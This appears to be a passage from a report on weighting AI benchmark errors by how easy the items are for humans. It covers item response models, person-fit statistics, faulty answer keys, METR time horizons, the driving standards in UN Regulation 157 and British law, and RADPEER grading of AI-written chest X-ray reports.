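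Both statistical models still assume that a more able system has a better chance on every item. A system that is better than another at proofs but worse at counting mugs breaks that assumption. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses an extended Rasch model that places AI models and items in a shared space, so that the chance of success also depends on the distance between them. An analysis like this can represent jaggedness by describing which items a model has trouble with, without weighting items by how easy they are for humans.

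### Lucky guesses and careless slips

Weights that depend on difficulty do appear once the statistics allow for guessing. Let L be the chance of success in the two-parameter model. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for the chance of guessing right. The four-parameter model also lowers the ceiling to d, to allow for careless slips:

chance of success = c + (d − c) × L

(In the three-parameter model, d = 1.) Jian and colleagues invented a ten-item test that shows how much this can matter. Its difficulties are −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first five items have a discrimination of 1 and the others 0.8. Five imaginary test-takers each solve four of the first five items and no others, each missing a different one of the five. When the model allows guessing, c is 0.20, as on a question with five options. When it also allows slips, d is 0.95.

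| Difficulty of the missed item | Two parameters | Three parameters (guessing) | Four parameters (guessing and slips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.755 | −0.999 | −0.886 |
| −1 | −0.755 | −1.239 | −1.352 |
| −2 | −0.755 | −1.437 | −1.817 |
| −3 | −0.755 | −1.570 | −0.535 |
| −4 | −0.755 | −1.642 | −0.189 |

In the two-parameter model, missing the easiest item instead of one of medium difficulty doesn't change the estimated ability. If the model also allows for guessing, it lowers the estimate from −0.999 to −1.642. If the model allows for both guessing and slips, it raises the estimate from −0.886 to −0.189.

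The estimates differ because each statistical model gives the items different weights. In all of them, the estimated ability is a value at which

sum over all items of: weight × (result − chance of success) = 0

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The next table gives the weights for a test-taker of ability 0, using the same c and d and a discrimination of 1 throughout.

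| Item difficulty | Two parameters | Three parameters | Four parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the three-parameter model, the weight equals the chance that a right answer came from knowledge rather than a guess. On the hardest item that chance is 8%, so a right answer there adds little credit. The test-taker who misses the easiest item loses nearly a full unit of credit and gets only part of it back for solving a harder one. This is probably the best statistical argument for something like an ease weight. The argument depends on guessing, though, and the weights are nearly equal again on open questions, where a blind guess is rarely right.

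Allowing for slips removes most of the weight from the easiest items, which an ease-weighted score weights most heavily. It also explains the jump in the last column of the estimates. As the missed item gets easier, missing it at first looks like stronger evidence of low ability, but below a difficulty of −2, a slip by a more able person becomes the better explanation.

That switch rests on very little evidence, since the test has only ten items. Under the four-parameter formula, the answers of the person who missed the easiest item are about 85% as likely at an ability of −1.8 as at −0.189. The example shows the direction in which the assumptions move the estimate, but the difference is too uncertain to justify ranking anyone by it.

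Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the slip parameter is worth including. Barton and Lord added it to the three-parameter model in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (1981). They found that it improved the fit in only two of four sets of exam data and left students' estimated abilities generally unchanged. According to Jian and colleagues, research on it then stagnated for more than two decades, until Reise and Waller (2003) revived interest by suggesting it for data on mental disorders.

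Later work turned to computerised adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the answers so far. In *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (2009), Rulison and Loken showed that early mistakes could make these tests considerably underestimate able students, even with 45 items, and that the slip parameter reduced this bias. Jian and colleagues also cite a reply by Green (2011), who objected that very able people rarely make such mistakes and that the supposed bias appears only because the researchers selected the unusual cases in which they do.

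Some of the apparent penalty for a slip comes from the ability scale. On a Rasch test with 100 items of difficulty 0, the estimated ability is the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones, so dropping from 99 right to 98 lowers it by 0.70, while dropping from 51 to 50 lowers it by 0.04. The scale is stretched near the top, so an extra error lowers a high estimate more than a middling one, whichever item is missed.

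The two sides are partly talking about different things. In *Estimation of a four-parameter item response theory model* (2010), Loken and Rulison found that the different models' estimates correlated almost perfectly on data that included slips. The estimates were less trustworthy at the extremes, where the margins of error too often missed the true value. Leading AI systems are at the top extreme on easy items, so the choice of model matters more for them than for most students.

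Assuming a slip rate that is too high can distort an ability estimate about as much as ignoring slips. In simulations by Jian and colleagues with a 45-item test, ignoring slips that occurred 3% of the time lowered the estimate for a test-taker of ability 2 by 0.128, while assuming 3% slips when there were none raised it by 0.159. Evaluators of AI systems can measure the rate with repeated attempts instead of guessing it.

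### Reporting the odd pattern separately

Evaluators can leave the measure of ability alone and report a second number for how surprising the pattern of answers is. The best-known person-fit statistic, l_z, starts from the logarithm of the chance of all the answers a test-taker gave, l. It then compares l with the value expected from someone of the same ability:

l_z = (l − expected value of l) ÷ (standard deviation of l)

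A strongly negative l_z means the answers were unlikely for someone with that ability. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, also writes the numerator as a sum over items of (result − chance of success) × log odds of success. The log odds are large when success is nearly certain, so failing a very easy item lowers l_z the most.

In the two-model example, both models have an estimated ability of about 1.12 on the Rasch scale. Someone with that ability has a 98% chance of answering each easy item correctly and a 57% chance for each hard one. Model B's l_z is 1.1, which is unremarkable, and model A's is −6.9. The models have the same accuracy, but model A's l_z shows that it got its score in a way that almost no person would.

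The usual rule flags values below −1.645, which should catch 5% of ordinary test-takers. In practice it catches fewer, because estimating ability from the same answers lowers the standard deviation of l_z below 1. In the two-model example it is about 0.82, so by the normal approximation the rule would flag only about 2%. A corrected version, l_z*, divides by a smaller standard deviation and gives −8.5 for model A and 1.3 for model B.

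Nearly every current model would probably be flagged because of jaggedness, so the size of the statistic is more useful than the flag. It can show whether one model's pattern is further from the human pattern than another model's is.

### Fewer effective items and uncertain ease

Unequal weights make a score noisier because the result depends on fewer items. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision is

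effective number of items = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

On the test with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, the loss is small, leaving 91 effective items with w = h, 81 with the odds and 80 with the cut-off. With 20 easy items and 80 hard ones, these figures would fall to 73, 24 and 20, and the odds weight would roughly double the margin of error.

Steep weights can reduce a test's precision even when all its items are easy. Suppose a test has 90 items at h = 0.95 and ten at h = 0.995. Weighting by the odds gives each item in the first group a weight of 19 and each item in the second a weight of 199. The ten items then have more than half of the total weight, and the test is only as precise as one with about 32 equally weighted items.

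The problem is worse for strong models because they make so few errors on easy items. A model with no errors on 80 easy items could still have a true error rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. To measure an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, an evaluator would need roughly 750 easy items.

The weights are uncertain too. If four out of four people solve an item and every value of h seemed equally likely beforehand, there is still a 5% chance that h is below 0.55. If 50 out of 50 people solve it, there is a 5% chance that h is below 0.94. The odds weight magnifies this uncertainty because it rises from 1.2 at h = 0.55 to 19 at h = 0.95.

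Using the same few answers to choose items and to measure their difficulty also makes the items look easier than they are. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, people got 80.3% of answers right on the 315 candidate seeds and 90.8% on the 136 that stayed in the test. A seed stayed only if at least three of its four solvers succeeded. If every candidate had been equally easy, with h = 0.803, this rule alone would have raised the measured figure to 87.6% by keeping the seeds with lucky solvers. The candidates certainly did differ in difficulty, but a new group of people would probably score below 90.8% on the 136 seeds.

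More human answers would fix much of this, and collecting them is practical for short questions. At about a minute per answer, 50 answers to each of the 544 prompts would take around 450 hours and would also supply the missing human results for the variants. Measuring h with 50 specialists for each research question would be much harder.

### Faulty answer keys

If the answer key to an easy question is wrong, the weighting can heavily penalize a model that made no mistake. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* measured how often this happens. It tested several leading models on questions from 15 older benchmarks, inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, and compared the average number of errors before and after correcting or removing the faulty questions. The table shows the results for the six sets of mathematics questions, which range from single-step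 sums to high school level.

| Benchmark | Share of apparent errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|
| SingleOp | 90% |
| SingleEq | 93% |
| MultiArith | 89% |
| SVAMP | 77% |
| GSM8K | 48% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 5% |

On the three simplest sets, about nine in ten apparent errors were the benchmark's fault. The questions there are not necessarily worse. Models make so few real mistakes on simple sums that the faulty questions account for most of what remains. Even so, a score that gave these sets extra weight would mostly have measured how often models disagreed with a bad key. (The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and stronger models would make the share higher still.)

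Wrong answer keys can badly distort the comparison in the two-model test. Suppose the keys for two of the 80 easy items are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly is then marked wrong on both. Another model happens to match the faulty keys but makes five real errors on hard items. Under the odds weight, the first model's two recorded errors count about 18 times as much as the second model's five real ones.

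Measuring h directly gives some protection against wrong answer keys. If people answer a question correctly and the key is wrong, few of them will match the key, so the measured h will be low and the question will get little weight. The evaluator loses this protection by taking ease from a school grade or an expert's rating, or by assuming that a variant is as easy as its original. The protection also fails when people misread the question in the same way as whoever wrote the key. Humanity's First Exam still needed its audit after the human check.

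Another protection is to weight items by discrimination. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which scores language models with the two-parameter model, points out that this could reduce the effect of mislabelled items. Strong and weak models are marked wrong on a mislabelled question about equally often, so it tends to have low discrimination and count for little. But a correctly labelled question that hits a blind spot shared by all models would also have low discrimination. The method could therefore hide the failures that an ease-weighted score is meant to expose, so checking the answer keys by hand is safer.

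Cleaning the benchmarks revealed weaknesses that the faulty questions had obscured. Three models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up when a division left no remainder, for instance answering 738 buses when exactly 737 were needed. Findings like these are more useful to a developer than a weighted total, and they require clean answer keys but no weights.

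### Training to the easy set

Once a score has consequences, developers have a reason to work on whatever improves it most. With the odds weight, fixing one easy error in the two-model example improves the score as much as fixing 44 hard ones. With w = h, it improves the score as much as fixing about three. If Model B solved all ten of the hard items it missed, its odds-weighted error rate would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

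The weighting is meant to create some of that pressure. Users benefit if developers respond by making their models count objects reliably in any picture. But easy questions are usually quick to write and vary, so a developer could instead train a model on thousands of close copies of a published test. That model could pass the test and still fail closely related questions, as happened with the Alice puzzle.

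To limit this risk, Kelly and colleagues published only 28 of their 136 families and kept the other 108 private. A private set makes it hard to train on the exact questions, but developers can still learn from the published families what kinds of question to expect. Evaluators therefore need new kinds of easy question from time to time, as well as new variants of old ones. Each batch requires new human answers and another audit, and skipping either does more harm when the weight is heavier.

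### Whether weighted scores predict anything better

The most practical test of a weighting is whether it predicts performance elsewhere better than plain accuracy does. Varshney, Mishra and Baral ran such a test in *ILDAE* (2022), although their weights favoured hard items and came from a machine. They trained a language model called RoBERTa-large under varying conditions, with less data, with some wrong labels and for different lengths of time. This gave 120 versions of it. An item's difficulty, d, was one minus the average probability that these versions gave to the right answer. Each item's weight was then proportional to

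1 + μ × d

where μ sets how strongly difficulty counts. The researchers scored 27 other models on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the results with the same models' accuracy on related tests. The weighted score had a 5.2% higher rank correlation with those results than plain accuracy did. The gain was largest on the test with the most difficult items.

The finding is mainly of historical interest. All 27 models were small ones from the BERT era, built from nine designs with three amounts of training data each, and all were tested on the same narrow task. The difficulty measure also rated some faulty questions as hard. The researchers inspected 50 SNLI items with very high difficulty scores and found that 72% were mislabelled or ambiguous. An item looks hard when models disagree with its wrong label, so the weighting must have given some of its largest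 weights to bad items.

The result also doesn't count for or against weighting by human ease. Varshney and colleagues deliberately avoided human difficulty because it may not match what is hard for a machine. But researchers could use their formula to test weighting by human ease. Replacing d with 1 − h and setting μ to −1 makes the weight h, while a positive μ gives more weight to items that people find hard and μ = 0 gives plain accuracy. Researchers could choose μ using one group of current models, then check on another group whether the resulting score predicts errors in real work. The sign of the best μ might well differ between a general assistant and a tool for mathematicians.

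## Existing schemes that grade errors by difficulty or avoidability

Evaluators can single out failures on easy cases without choosing a weight function. Some AI benchmarks report results by difficulty, while regulators and hospitals use rules that excuse an error only if a competent person might also have made it.

### Pairs of easier and harder questions

A model's success on a proof doesn't show that it could have counted mugs, because the two tasks need different skills. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by pairing questions so that the harder one requires everything the easier one does and more. For example, one easier question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are.

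The ConsisEval benchmark has 732 pairs of questions, one easier and one harder, in school mathematics, programming and instruction following. The easier questions came from existing benchmarks. GPT-4 drafted the harder versions, and human annotators chose the best draft for each pair, then checked and corrected it.

The main result is a consistency score, the chance that a model solves the easier question given that it solves the harder one:

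consistency score = (sum over all pairs of: chance on the easier × chance on the harder) ÷ (sum over all pairs of: chance on the harder)

Suppose a model is given two pairs of questions. In the first pair, it has a 90% chance of answering the easier question correctly and an 80% chance on the harder one. In the second, the chances are 50% and 20%. Its consistency score is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 82%, while its average accuracy on the easier questions is 70%.

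One minus this score is a weighted error rate on the easier questions, where each weight is the model's own chance of solving the harder partner. Failing an easier question counts heavily only if the model can usually solve the harder one, and nobody has to measure human ease, h. But the weights also penalize weak models too little. If the model in the example lost its 20% chance of solving the second harder question, that pair would drop out and the model's score would rise to 90%, even though the model had become worse.

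In these now-dated results, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%, and Baichuan2-7B had the lowest, 51.0%. In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo scored 96.8%, only slightly above its 96.2% accuracy on the easier questions. For a model that strong, pairing easy and hard questions adds little to testing the easy ones alone. Llama 2 7B scored 57.9%, compared with 34.3% accuracy on the easier questions, but it solved only 4.7% of the harder ones, so its score is based on very few successes.

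To separate consistency from ability, Yang and colleagues also compare the score with two bounds. The lower bound is the model's average accuracy on the easier questions, which the score would equal if success on the easier questions were unrelated to success on the harder ones. The upper bound assumes that the model's chance of answering each easier question correctly exceeds its chance on the paired harder question by the same margin. In the example, the bounds are 70% and 88%, and the model's score is two thirds of the way from the lower to the upper.

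### Time horizons

The AI-testing organisation METR treats difficulty as a continuous scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* relates a model's success to the time that human experts need for a task. The current version, which METR introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. For most of them, METR paid professionals to attempt the task and averaged the times of the successful attempts. Each model gets six attempts per task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve of the form

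chance of success = 1/(1 + (human time ÷ 50% horizon)^β)

The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the model should succeed 50% and 80% of the time. At the 80% horizon the odds of success are 4 to 1, so (50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)^β = 4. If a model unexpectedly fails short tasks, the curve flattens, β falls and the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon grows.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. METR had last updated the file in May. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

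| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied failures on 5-minute tasks | Implied failures on 1-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 4.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 1.6% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet the curve implies that it fails five-minute tasks about three times as often, which a single horizon would not show. This difference in failure rates may not be real, because the 95% margin for Claude's 80% horizon (27 to 170 minutes) contains Gemini's (52 to 159 minutes). METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which affects the top row.

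The implied failure rates on short tasks depend heavily on the shape of the curve. METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to broken tasks and the choice of method. Correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered even the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

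The curve is also a poor predictor of which tasks a model will fail, because the time a task takes humans leaves much of its difficulty for the model unexplained. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Most people may be unable to do even a short task. METR's professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and the task times come only from successful attempts, so they don't show how many of the professionals failed.

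### Why results on hard questions are not enough

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* tests whether improvement on hard questions carries over to easy ones. The researchers estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models and divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training on hard questions often improved results on hard questions but left results on easy ones unchanged or worse. The largest gains were on questions about as difficult as those in the training set.

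This is a good reason to test the whole range of difficulty, since a benchmark with only the hardest problems cannot show whether a model has lost accuracy on the easiest. The finding seems to conflict with ConsisEval, where training on harder data made models more consistent. But ConsisEval's harder questions contain the easier ones, while a question that most models fail may share no steps with one that most models solve. The models in both studies were small or old by current standards.

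The same paper warns against using human-based labels to measure difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. By contrast, the difficulty labels in *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which were estimated from models' answers, mostly matched human judgements on three datasets. Part of that agreement resulted from the choice of models, because the developers had selected those whose difficulty rankings best matched those of human annotators.

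Evaluators can still report results by human ease despite the warning. Sun and colleagues note that human labels mainly reflect what people find difficult, which is the information needed to report failures on cases that are easy for humans.

### The competent and careful driver

Regulators of automated cars have to decide which collisions are excusable. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car controls its own steering and speed at up to 130 km/h. It applies to roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex uses simulations of a competent and careful human driver to distinguish preventable collisions from unpreventable ones.

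The annex describes two models of this driver. In the first, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then 0.6 seconds to reach full braking force. In the second, the driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the danger.

For a slower car cutting in from the next lane, the regulation gives a formula. If the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision when

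time to collision > speed difference ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to collision is the gap divided by the speed difference, measured when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The first term on the right allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows about a third of a second before braking starts.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 120 km/h and the other car cuts in at 80 km/h. The speed difference is 11.1 m/s, so the threshold is 0.93 + 0.35, or 1.28 seconds, which is a gap of about 14 metres. If the gap is 20 metres, the time to collision is 1.8 seconds, and a crash would break the rule. If the gap is 10 metres, the time is 0.9 seconds, and this clause does not require the car to avoid a crash.

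The car still has to reduce the danger when an accident is classed as unpreventable. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* states that the system should avoid preventable accidents and can only limit the severity of unpreventable ones. Human ability is a minimum standard under the regulation, because automated systems are also expected to prevent some collisions that a human could not, and they must avoid any collision that they safely can.

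Unlike an ease-weighted score, this rule doesn't penalise the most obvious failures more heavily. Hitting a car that cut in 60 metres ahead counts the same as hitting one that cut in 15 metres ahead, although almost any attentive driver would avoid the first. Hitting one that cut in 14 metres ahead doesn't break the rule, though that crash is hardly more difficult to avoid than one at 15 metres.

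The simulated driver is more practical than h because an inspector can calculate the threshold from speeds and distances without recruiting anyone. But its reaction times are assumptions, and the annex models only three situations: a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane and revealing something ahead, and a car braking suddenly. The annex has no formula for errors that people would hardly ever make, such as stopping for a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus.

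### Britain's standard for self-driving vehicles

British law has a similar standard, but it applies to the overall safety of vehicles. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes setting the standard at that level and no higher.

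The department argues that this standard is already higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It also says in its draft that comparison data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the rules. The choice of reference group matters as much here as it does for h. A crash that many real drivers would have because they were on their phones could still count as avoidable by a careful driver.

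However, a good overall safety record can hide failures in easy situations. Suppose careful drivers would have ten crashes over some distance, all in situations that are nearly impossible to handle. An automated fleet that had five crashes over the same distance, all into stationary vehicles in clear view, would be safer overall but would fail where people almost never do. A comparison of crash rates would miss this problem, which a rule about individual collisions would catch.

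The department proposes to judge behaviour as well as outcomes. Its ten draft principles include detecting hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. It rejected a numerical target for now, partly because early deployments are too small to show reliably whether vehicles have met one. This approach is vague, however. Consultation responses produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" driving, and public workshop participants found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

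New international rules apply the same standard to fully driverless cars. A UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They require the cars to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must show this through a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and by monitoring the vehicles once they are on the road.

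### Misses that a radiologist should not make

Hospitals use the American College of Radiology's RADPEER scale when one radiologist reviews another's work. A score of 1 means that the reviewer agrees with the original reading. A 2 means that the original reading missed something a radiologist would not ordinarily be expected to catch, and a 3 means that it missed something radiologists should catch most of the time. The letter "a" marks a clinically insignificant difference and "b" a significant one. RADPEER thus grades avoidability and clinical significance separately and does not specify how to weigh one against the other.

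*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to AI-written reports. Five models wrote reports on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients. Three chest radiologists graded these reports and the hospital's original ones without knowing their source. The table shows the share of gradings in each category of clinically significant miss.

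| Source of the report | Understandable (2b) | Unacceptable (3b) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 15.0% | 5.3% | 20.3% |
| MedGemma | 11.1% | 16.8% | 27.9% |
| Hospital radiologists | 16.4% | 13.9% | 30.3% |
| MAIRA-2 | 12.3% | 24.5% | 36.8% |
| MedVersa | 12.6% | 25.9% | 38.4% |
| Lingshu | 14.2% | 43.0% | 57.1% |

MedGemma had slightly fewer significant misses in total than the hospital's radiologists, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but it had more unacceptable ones (p = 0.02). The rate of understandable misses varied little, from 11% to 16%, while the rate of unacceptable ones ranged from 5% to 43%. On these X-rays, nearly all of the difference between the models came from misses that reviewers thought a radiologist should not make.

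One patient, a 26-year-old man with chest pain, had a large collapsed right lung. Lingshu's report did not mention it, while the other four models' reports did. A reviewer applying RADPEER would score the miss a 3, because a radiologist should normally see a collapse that large, and make it a 3b because the miss could change the patient's treatment. Lingshu detected none of the nine collapsed lungs in the study, though the hospital's radiologists detected seven.

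In another case, a 79-year-old man was short of breath and his X-ray showed uncertain shadows around the airways. A CT scan confirmed signs consistent with fluid in the lungs, which MAIRA-2 and MedVersa had not reported. One reviewer could call this a 2b, because the finding mattered but the X-ray was ambiguous. Another might point to the enlarged blood vessels on the X-ray and call it a 3b. Under RADPEER, each reviewer decides individually, although a hospital could show the X-ray to a panel and count how many notice the problem.

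The comparison with human radiologists has limits. Some radiologists worked during a national doctors' strike that increased their workload, which may have made them look worse. Others may have seen the CT scan before finishing their report, which would have made them look better.

The scale also favours reports that mention everything. MedGemma's reports had a median length of 275 words, compared with five for the radiologists' reports. Lim and colleagues suggest that listing possibilities helped MedGemma's RADPEER results but made its reports harder to use. For the man with the collapsed lung, MedGemma wrongly described compressed lung tissue as a possible tumour, infection or fluid. An evaluator who penalises easy misses therefore has to count false alarms too.

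Scores reported as "RADPEER" are not always comparable. *Disease probability-enhanced follow-up chest X-ray radiology report summary generation* reports RADPEER scores for AI on a five-point scale that ranks disagreements mainly by their clinical impact. That version leaves out whether a colleague should have caught the finding, so it measures something closer to harm than to avoidability.

### A pass mark, a profile or a weighted total

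UN Regulation 157 sets a pass mark, and METR's curve gives a profile across levels of difficulty, so neither produces a weighted total. The earlier test with 80 easy items (h = 0.95) and 20 hard ones (h = 0.30) shows the difference. The table adds two models and a rule that fails any model that gets more than 2% of the easy items wrong.

| Model | Errors on easy items | Errors on hard items | Error rate weighted by h | 2% limit on easy errors |
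|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5% | 0% | 11.6% | Fails |
| B | 0% | 50% | 3.7% | Passes |
| C | 2.5% | 0% | 2.3% | Fails |
| D | 0% | 100% | 7.3% | Passes |

The weighted total puts model C first because its perfect results on hard items make up for two easy mistakes. Under the pass mark, those results can't offset the mistakes, so C fails, while D passes despite solving no hard items. That outcome may be right for a system that has to handle routine cases unsupervised, but it would make no sense for a research assistant. Evaluators can avoid accepting models like D by adding a minimum score for hard items or by ranking the passing models by their results on hard items. Humanity's First Exam could serve as the easy part, with its own minimum score.

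Pass marks and profiles are also less sensitive than steep weights to small errors in h, because such errors usually leave an item in the same band. But a pass mark is sensitive to sampling error. Model C fails because of two mistakes on 80 items, and its true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 9%. Readers can see this uncertainty in a profile with margins of error, but not in a verdict of "fails".

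Profiles let readers decide what matters, which is useful when they want models for different jobs but less useful when a regulator must make a yes-or-no decision. Regulation 157 can work as a pass mark because authorities can refuse to approve a car that doesn't meet it, but a developer can release a model that fails a benchmark unless customers or regulators insist on a pass.
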